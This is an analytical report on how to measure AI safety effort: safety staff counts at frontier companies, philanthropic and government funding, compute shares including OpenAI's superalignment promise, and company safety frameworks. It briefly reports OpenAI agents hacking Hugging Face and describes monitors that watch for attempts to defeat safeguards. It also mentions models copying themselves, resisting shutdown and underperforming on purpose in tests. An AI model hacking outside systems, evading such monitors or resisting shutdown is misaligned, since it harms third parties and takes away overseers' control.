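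The post's totals are slightly inconsistent. Its text gives 629 technical FTEs, but the total printed under its table is 645. The rows add up to 629, so the text is right. The 645 seems to be left over from before a correction, when the list included the nonprofit Apart Research twice. Three of the groups had closed or stopped technical work by 2025, and removing their 25 FTEs leaves 604. The text also gives 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations, but the table lists 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. Adding 604 and 489 gives 1,093, so the rounded total of 1,100 still holds.

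#### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to the technical figures from 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of people grew by 21% a year, doubling in a little over three and a half years. The true rate was probably higher, because McAleese, for simplicity, gave every organisation its present size in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early figures and makes the growth look slower, as McAleese acknowledged when a commenter objected that the 2015 estimate was too high.

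80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes much faster growth, from "a few dozen" people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It puts the increase at 3,000%, which works out to more than 50% a year. That rate depends on a vague starting number, and the headcounts include everyone working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI, not only technical researchers.

The difference between 21% and 50% annual growth matters for whether safety research is keeping up with the rest of AI. One commenter on McAleese's post estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30% to 40% a year. By that estimate, safety researchers would be a shrinking share of the total at 21% growth and a growing share at 50%. 80,000 Hours thinks the AI industry's staff is growing faster than the safety field.

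#### The case that 1,100 is too low

Commenters on McAleese's post argued that it counts only people at organisations known for AI safety, who are fewer than all those working on AI safety. It omits many university researchers who don't use the label, and several Chinese groups. Some entries also looked low. A commenter who worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical safety staff at about 18, against 10 in the table, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30.

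One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions consistently raised the figures for past years. The 2016 estimate, for example, went from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. The commenter suggested that if later revisions do the same to the 2025 figure, the true number is 50% to 100% higher. This argument is weaker than it looks, because part of the revision came from a new assumption that organisations had always been their present size, which raises past figures even if the earlier count missed no one.

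The table also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre's staff thought only about a quarter of them did relevant work.

The number of former BlueDot Impact students working in AI safety is a better reason to suspect an undercount. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's AI safety courses now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If McAleese's total included all of them, students from one training organisation would make up about nine-tenths of the field, which is hard to believe. Either the total is too low or BlueDot defines safety jobs much more broadly.

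80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from AGI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Neither source shows a calculation, and Todd says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates that are still unpublished. But 80,000 Hours and Todd know the field well, and McAleese's list has omissions, so 1,100 is best treated as a low estimate.

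Counting trainees could also change the total considerably. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, which is more people than McAleese counted in total. If each fellowship lasted three months, they would add about 500 FTEs. Hilton's rules would probably exclude many of them because they are still learning the work, although some fellows produce research that others use.

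### Safety staff at four companies

Frontier companies rarely say how many people work in their safety departments. When several declined to give figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public material for people who did safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

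Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or at most about 3.4%. The column reporting the count, which Mint republished, gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, where Glass.ai found 119. That leaves 254 at the other three companies.

Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include preventing chatbots from sending users into psychosis as well as aligning models with human values. It also counted safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which reward people for reporting flaws and are often open to outsiders. The search may therefore have included some people who were not regular employees, and it may also have missed employees whose profiles didn't mention safety.

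OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figures were too low, but none gave its own. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team contributing across the company. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily work is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not answer.

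Anthropic's objection is plausible, because an engineer can make a model safer without belonging to a safety team. But if safety is part of everyone's job, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is doing more or less safety work than before. Three companies disputed the count when they could have corrected it, so they are partly responsible for the uncertainty.

Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true number would be about 750, or under 7% of employees. The rest include salespeople, lawyers and accountants as well as people making models more powerful, so comparing safety research with capabilities research would require the number of technical staff in each.

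| Company | McAleese, 2025: technical + governance | Glass.ai, March 2026 | The company's response or a director's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 + 10 | No separate figure | About 200, from a foundation director |
| Google DeepMind | 30 + 10 | No separate figure | "Extensive team" |
| Anthropic | 40 + none listed | 119 | More than 119 |
| xAI | Not listed | No separate figure | No answer |
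| All four | 105 | 373 | None |

### OpenAI: 15 people or 200

Zico Kolter, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people work on safety there, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge. Kolter also chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee but is not on the for-profit company's board. He oversees the safety work and gave the figure in court, so it deserves more trust than an outsider's guess. However, it is a round number, and their article gives no breakdown by team.

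It is also 13 times the 15 technical FTEs in McAleese's count. Growth explains very little of the difference, because McAleese's post appeared only about eight months before the testimony, and at 21% a year 15 people would have become 17 in that time. McAleese also lists ten governance staff at OpenAI in a separate table, which brings the total to 25.

The definitions differ much more. McAleese meant to count teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. Kolter included a team that builds guardrails and runs evaluations, a team that applies OpenAI's safety framework, an alignment team, a team that writes rules for how models should behave, and others that carry out investigations. Of these, only the alignment team clearly fits McAleese's description. The team that applies the safety framework also belongs in a count of safety research in the narrow sense if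 its members test for dangerous capabilities.

People who have worked at OpenAI make a similar distinction. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of superpowerful AI had left within several months. Those departures would have greatly reduced a narrow count but had much less effect on one that included everyone who worked on guardrails and policy.

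McAleese and Glass.ai both counted Anthropic's staff, so comparing their counts gives a rough test of how much the definition matters. Glass.ai's broad search found 119 people, about three times the 40 on McAleese's narrower list. Multiplying OpenAI's numbers by three raises 15 to 45, or 25 to 75. By this calculation, the broader definition and the smaller effects together explain 30 to 60 of the 185 people in the gap, roughly a sixth to a third. McAleese could have missed the rest, or OpenAI could have a much larger share of its safety staff working on guardrails and policy than Anthropic does.

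This test relies on one company and on two estimates that may both be too low. If Anthropic is right that it has many more than 119 safety staff, the definition would explain more of the gap at OpenAI too. The sizes of OpenAI's teams would show which explanation is right. If the alignment team has about 15 members, McAleese's figure was accurate for the work it was meant to cover. If the team has 80, the figure was far too low, and McAleese's method may have undercounted other companies too. "About 200" is the best available answer for safety in the broad sense, and there is no reliable public figure for the narrow sense.

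Kolter's testimony also gives some reason to think that Glass.ai missed people. If 200 of the 373 people it found were at OpenAI and 119 at Anthropic, only 54 would be left for Google DeepMind and xAI together. That number is possible but surprisingly low for a broad search, given that one of McAleese's commenters put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40.

### What comparisons with other fields can show

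80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand people with the staff of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. Each is one of many organisations in its field, so the comparison is good evidence that far fewer people work on the risks of advanced AI than on conservation or public health.

Many employees of a conservation charity manage land or raise money, and much of the World Health Organization's work is practical or administrative, whereas McAleese's technical count consists mostly of research groups. The comparison therefore does not show that AI has fewer researchers in the same proportion. A closer comparison would count only researchers in both fields, or also include everyone who applies the research in both.

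Comparing sizes also cannot show how many people would be enough. A reader asked Hilton whether the 400 should become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later suggested that the minimum might be a few thousand FTEs, after looking at large technical projects such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000. These figures are rough because McAleese got them from ChatGPT with web search. McAleese also cited two extremes: Isaac Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone, and the Apollo programme, which needed about 400,000 people.

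The genome project and the vaccine are encouraging, but citing only successes leaves out efforts of the same size that failed. Both projects also had clear aims from the start. The genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like, whereas alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution and how close they are to one.

If McAleese's minimum and 80,000 Hours' estimate are both right, the field may already have enough people to make serious progress. That would weaken the claim that too few people work on the problem, although those people would still need to work on the right parts of it. A commenter replied to McAleese that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. If the danger is large, this is a good argument for expanding the field.

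### AI agents and the value of a headcount

A headcount is useful partly because one researcher can do only so much work in a day. AI agents are making that limit less important. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent, which might write code, monitor an experiment or look for the cause of a fault. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

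eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays amount to 24.8 hours of running time, often spread across several agents at once. This does not mean that each researcher now does the work of four, because an agent could spend all those hours on a failed attempt, or finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

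A headcount also doesn't reflect how much more help some researchers get from agents than others. OpenAI found that its median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, while those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

AI agents could change safety's share of the work without anyone joining or leaving. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 other researchers, so safety is 10% of the headcount. If agents do one workday of work per day for each safety researcher and 3.1 for each of the others, the daily total, including the researchers' own work, is 200 workdays for safety and 3,690 for everything else. Safety's share is then about 5%. If safety researchers used more agents per person than the others, the headcount would understate safety's share.

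OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do safety and alignment research. A team of ten people with thousands of agents might then accomplish more than 200 people with few agents. The 3.1 figure covers OpenAI's whole research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI gives no separate figure for safety teams, so readers cannot tell from it whether agents help safety researchers as much as they help the people who make models more capable.

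## How to trace the money and computing power

A shortage of computing power, or "compute", can limit a safety team more than a shortage of people. AI agents run on it, and many safety experiments need a lot of it. For example, to test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, researchers have to train and run both repeatedly. Their employer could use the same chips to serve customers or build its next model.

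A donor can pay a nonprofit's salaries and rent chips for it, but usually can't buy it access to a frontier company's unreleased models. The company therefore decides how much safety research is done on those models.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on would lower the chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk assumed. These percentages also depend on assumptions about how quickly compute produces useful safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing that the source of the compute matters. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and so gives safety researchers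 more time, while taking it from customers does not.

### Philanthropy

The clearest figures come from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The grant-maker expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

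The August 2026 total counts commitments and may include grants that will last for years, as many of the largest do. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. While commitments are growing this fast, they will exceed what grantees spend in the same year. Outsiders also can't check the total by adding up published grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* tried to use Coefficient Giving's public list, but the value of the unpublished grants was unknown.

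The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger donor. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it gave only about $41 million in grants that year. It has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

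Much of that money is for other causes. In March 2026 OpenAI listed the foundation's programmes as life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community work. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. "Resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million, but Zaremba does not give the actual split. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion to resilience and curing diseases together, so that figure overstates its pledge to AI safety.

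Other donors may follow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, mentions dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, some of it as investments rather than grants.

### Governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and studies their risks. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The second figure is the value of machines that other scientists also use, so it is not part of the institute's budget.

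HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the institute but does not give the period it covers. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if it all came in one year, but would increase it by less than half if spread over four. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with far less, up to $10 million that Congress set aside in 2024.

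Some large pledges are not cash. The Treasury's plan includes a new biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value. OpenAI's $1 billion pledge for cyberdefence in September 2026 consisted of subsidised access to its tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*.

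### Companies

Company spending is the hardest of the three to trace. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no amount. A reader can make a rough guess from headcounts. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies, though the companies dispute that number. If we assume each person costs $1 million a year, the four companies would be spending about $370 million a year on safety staff, not counting compute.

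Anthropic, unlike most companies, has published a figure for compute. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and that research led by AI used about 12%. *AI is now building its own successor* (Scripps News) reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The EconoTimes account is more credible because it gives the dates and says what each percentage is a share of. Scripps News may have merged two separate figures. The 6% figure covers only one week and excludes compute used to serve customers.

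### Setting the totals against AI investment

| Source | Latest figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million for AI resilience | Published, but without safety's share |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million | Published, but with no period for the addition |
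| Safety staff at four companies | About $370 million a year | A guess from a disputed headcount |
| Anthropic's safety compute | 6% of research compute | Its own estimate for one week |
| Newer donors | Tens of billions of dollars | A hope |

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the foundation's $130 million and the British institute's annual budget come to roughly $1.2 billion. This total is too high for safety research in the narrow sense, because it includes some cybersecurity and child protection. But it leaves out smaller donors, other governments and the companies' own spending.

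CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI alone is on track to burn that amount this year. The $1.2 billion in outside funding is less than 3% of it. Cash burn is spending minus income, so OpenAI's total spending is higher, and the outside funding would be an even smaller share of the whole industry's spending.

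Investment figures are easy to count twice. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. These are almost certainly the same round at two stages, since 730 plus 122 is 852, so adding them would nearly double the true amount.

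### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The words "to date" limit the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but some reports left out this limit. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14* described the team as having "20% of OpenAI's compute".

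The timing was unclear too. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. To see how much the timing matters, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and that its total capacity then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800.

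| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of all capacity as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. Even under the most generous reading that fits "to date", safety would get 20 of the company's 800 units of capacity by the fourth year, or 2.5%.

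In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing six people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also complained publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

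In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker, in an article that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips or of hours, the team's share of computing power was even smaller. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

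The two articles support each other, but some people may have spoken to both publications, so there may be fewer than ten separate sources. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the promised compute could be worth more than $1 billion. At $1 billion, the gap between 20% and 2% is worth about $900 million, more than five times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024.

OpenAI can argue that it hasn't broken its promise, but The New Yorker's account makes that hard to believe. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year is far below most of the readings in the table, but it fits the one that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year, and in principle OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. It also promised the compute for work on the problem, not only for one team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. According to the magazine, though, when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then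 OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. If she had expected the compute to arrive later, she would presumably have said so.

### When a safety cost is part of ordinary operations

Another 20% figure, from August 2026, is unrelated to the 2023 promise. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the monitoring works.

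1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

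OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than training it. The 20% is relative to the monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's compute. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 30 units of inference within that total, monitoring adds 6 units, or just under 6% of the new total of 106.

An outsider could easily miss this cost. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the cost reflects internal research, but another company might record the same work under security or training costs. Other safety costs are even harder to see. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts said that investigating the hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. OpenAI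 also paused some training for two weeks, and such a delay may never appear in a safety budget.

There is a good case for counting monitoring as work on existential risk. People who fear a loss of control worry that a model will try to disable its safeguards, and a monitor might catch such an attempt in time. Researchers could also learn from the logs how misbehaviour starts.

Monitoring belongs in a safety budget, but on a separate line from research. Developing a better detector is research, but running the same detector on more activity mostly isn't. A company would also want to prevent data theft and damage to its systems even if it weren't concerned about extinction.

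Counting monitoring as safety research can make a company look much better. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research and development, including 6 for safety research, and then starts monitoring 50 of those units, which takes 10 more units. Safety's share would rise from 6% to 14.5% (16 out of 110), although the safety researchers would have no more compute than before.

### What a company would have to publish

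Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to report how it allocates compute and to let outside evaluators check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a more detailed scheme, in which a company would log the hours, type of chip, user and purpose of every job that runs on its chips. It would then adjust for the power of different chips, classify each job, and publish the totals.

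Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in capability research, and they warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, which is accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But if that figure means six percentage points of all compute, the error is as large as the share of research compute that Anthropic says it spends on safety, so checking a promise about safety compute would require a more precise audit.

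To make a promise like OpenAI's checkable, a company would have to publish at least:

1. The starting amount, in a standard unit of computing, and whether it includes chips that the company has ordered but not yet received.
2. The amount due each quarter.
3. The kinds of work that qualify, with separate totals for research, monitoring and ordinary product safety.
4. The compute that safety researchers actually used, adjusted for the quality of the chips, and the requests that managers refused.
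5. The name of an outside auditor who can inspect the logs and publish the result without the company's approval.

It would also help to know whether the extra compute was taken from customers or from capability researchers, because Gan's model gives different results in the two cases.

Companies may object that their total compute is a trade secret. An auditor could instead inspect the logs privately and publish only the percentage of the promised compute that the company had delivered. If OpenAI had agreed to such quarterly reports in July 2023, the first could have appeared that October, seven months before the team closed.

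## How to find out what a safety department does and may stop

Staff and computing power help a safety department find what is wrong with a model. Whether the company then changes its plans depends on who has the power to hold back a release or stop a training run. Companies publish rules about who has that power, and in 2026 they stopped or delayed enough work for outsiders to compare the rules with what happened.

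### What safety departments do

Companies often rename and merge their safety teams, so a team's name is a poor guide to its work. It is easier to start from six functions that most safety departments perform.

| Function | What it delivers | Which harm it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training methods and papers | Loss of control |
| Interpretability | Ways to read a model's internal activity | Loss of control, especially deception |
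| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Test results, and a judgement on whether a model has crossed a threshold | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control |
| Safeguards against misuse | Refusals, filters, identity checks and bans | Anything from scams to weapons |
| Rules for model behaviour | A public rulebook, and training based on it | Mostly everyday harm |
| Monitoring and incident response | Alerts, investigations and interrupted runs | Both everyday harm and loss of control |

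The OpenAI groups that Zico Kolter described in court fit this list fairly well. Lopatto and Field's account mentions no separate interpretability team, but other teams may do that work.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find the worst that a model could do in the wrong hands. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They start with automated tests and may go on to "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

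Safeguards against misuse are harder to classify. The team that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent may also stop it from writing romance scams, and only the first has much to do with catastrophe. Rules for model behaviour mostly concern everyday matters. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and now deals with political manipulation through its usage policies and the Model Spec, its rulebook for how models should behave. But a rule requiring a model to accept being shut down would matter a great deal for loss of control, if training made the model follow it.

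Alignment and interpretability research are the most closely connected to existential risk, and their output is the hardest for outsiders to judge. A paper on deception reduces the risk only if it changes how a company trains or monitors its models. One good sign is that a company routinely uses a technique. For example, OpenAI's monitoring system includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity.

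Monitoring can lead most directly to a stop. Under the 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity themselves, and its published procedure does not mention asking an executive first. This allows the teams to interrupt an experiment, but the rules for holding back a finished product are in the company's safety framework.

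### Six questions to ask of a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. The documents are long, but the answers to six questions cover the main points.

1. Harm: what kinds of harm count, and how large must they be?
2. Trigger: which ability or test result sets off the rules?
3. Consequence: must the company hold back a release, restrict use by its own staff, or stop training?
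4. Decision: who decides that a model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are good enough?
5. Exceptions: what allows the company to go ahead anyway?
6. Force: what happens if the company breaks the rules or rewrites them?

#### OpenAI

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025 and was in force when the company made its summer 2026 decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

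OpenAI's framework is about "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability and sets two thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
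| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

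A model that reaches High in either of the first two rows needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. If a model reaches Critical in any row, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

When a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI requires only better security, which mainly protects the model from theft. The company could therefore release a model that speeds up AI research considerably without adding any safeguard against that ability.

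The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that version 2 is clearer than the first version but not much of a commitment, because it generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that safeguards work. The criticism is fair, since the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and honest people could disagree about whether a one in 1,000 chance of severe harm is low enough.

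#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed more fundamentally. The first version, from 2023, set out the protections the company would need at each level of model ability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. TraeAI's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* reports that the new version dropped the pause commitment and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If the ability of Anthropic's models to do AI research passes a certain level, the company must publish an argument that identifies the risks from misalignment and explains how it is dealing with them. According to TraeAI, the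 nonprofit SaferAI lowered its rating of the policy from 2.2 to 1.9, which is in its "weak" category.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic relies mainly on publishing Risk Reports on the dangers and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of those goals, including finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can check whether the company meets such goals, but meeting them does not necessarily stop a dangerous model. By July the policy had reached version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anyone who quotes the policy should give the version number, because a promise from 2023 may no longer apply.

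#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, the acceleration of AI research, and harmful manipulation, which it describes as the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework five months earlier, so the two companies disagreed about whether a safety framework should cover this kind of risk.

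The September 2025 version also addresses models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. It extends safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This matters because a system might escape control before the company sells it.

#### California's SB 53 and the legal version of a framework

All three frameworks began as voluntary documents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives some published rules legal force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident,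 to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that it sets thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies parts of that framework to particular legal requirements.

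Critics see the new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as a retreat. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking this framework, but that the framework omits the rule about halting development at the Critical threshold. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers some that only employees use. The halting rule is OpenAI's strictest promise, and OpenAI may still keep it, but SB 53 may not require it to.

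### How far the thresholds are from an existential catastrophe

The figures in these documents describe disasters much smaller than an existential catastrophe.

| Standard | Harm |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
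| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Existential catastrophe | Permanent loss of most of humanity's potential |

The pathogen in the earlier example killed a billion people, 20 million times SB 53's figure of 50, but did not count as existential because civilisation would probably have recovered. So when a company announces that a model has crossed a "catastrophic" or "critical" threshold, it is not saying that the model could end humanity.

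The low figures are still sensible. People can test whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen or breaks into a well-defended network, but not whether it would cause extinction. A system that took over the world would probably need some of these abilities, so a company that waited for evidence of an existential threat would act far too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to the existential level. OpenAI warns in its framework that a major acceleration of AI research could outpace the company's oversight and endanger human control of the system.

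More seriously, some routes to existential catastrophe cross none of these thresholds. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of human influence, in which no single model does anything dramatic, would be very hard to measure. A president could replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems without a model that designs pathogens, and the systems' obedience would look like successful alignment.

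Some abilities clearly connected to loss of control also lack their own thresholds. Version 2's "Research Categories" include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI studies these abilities and may respond to them, but they do not trigger the rule about halting development.

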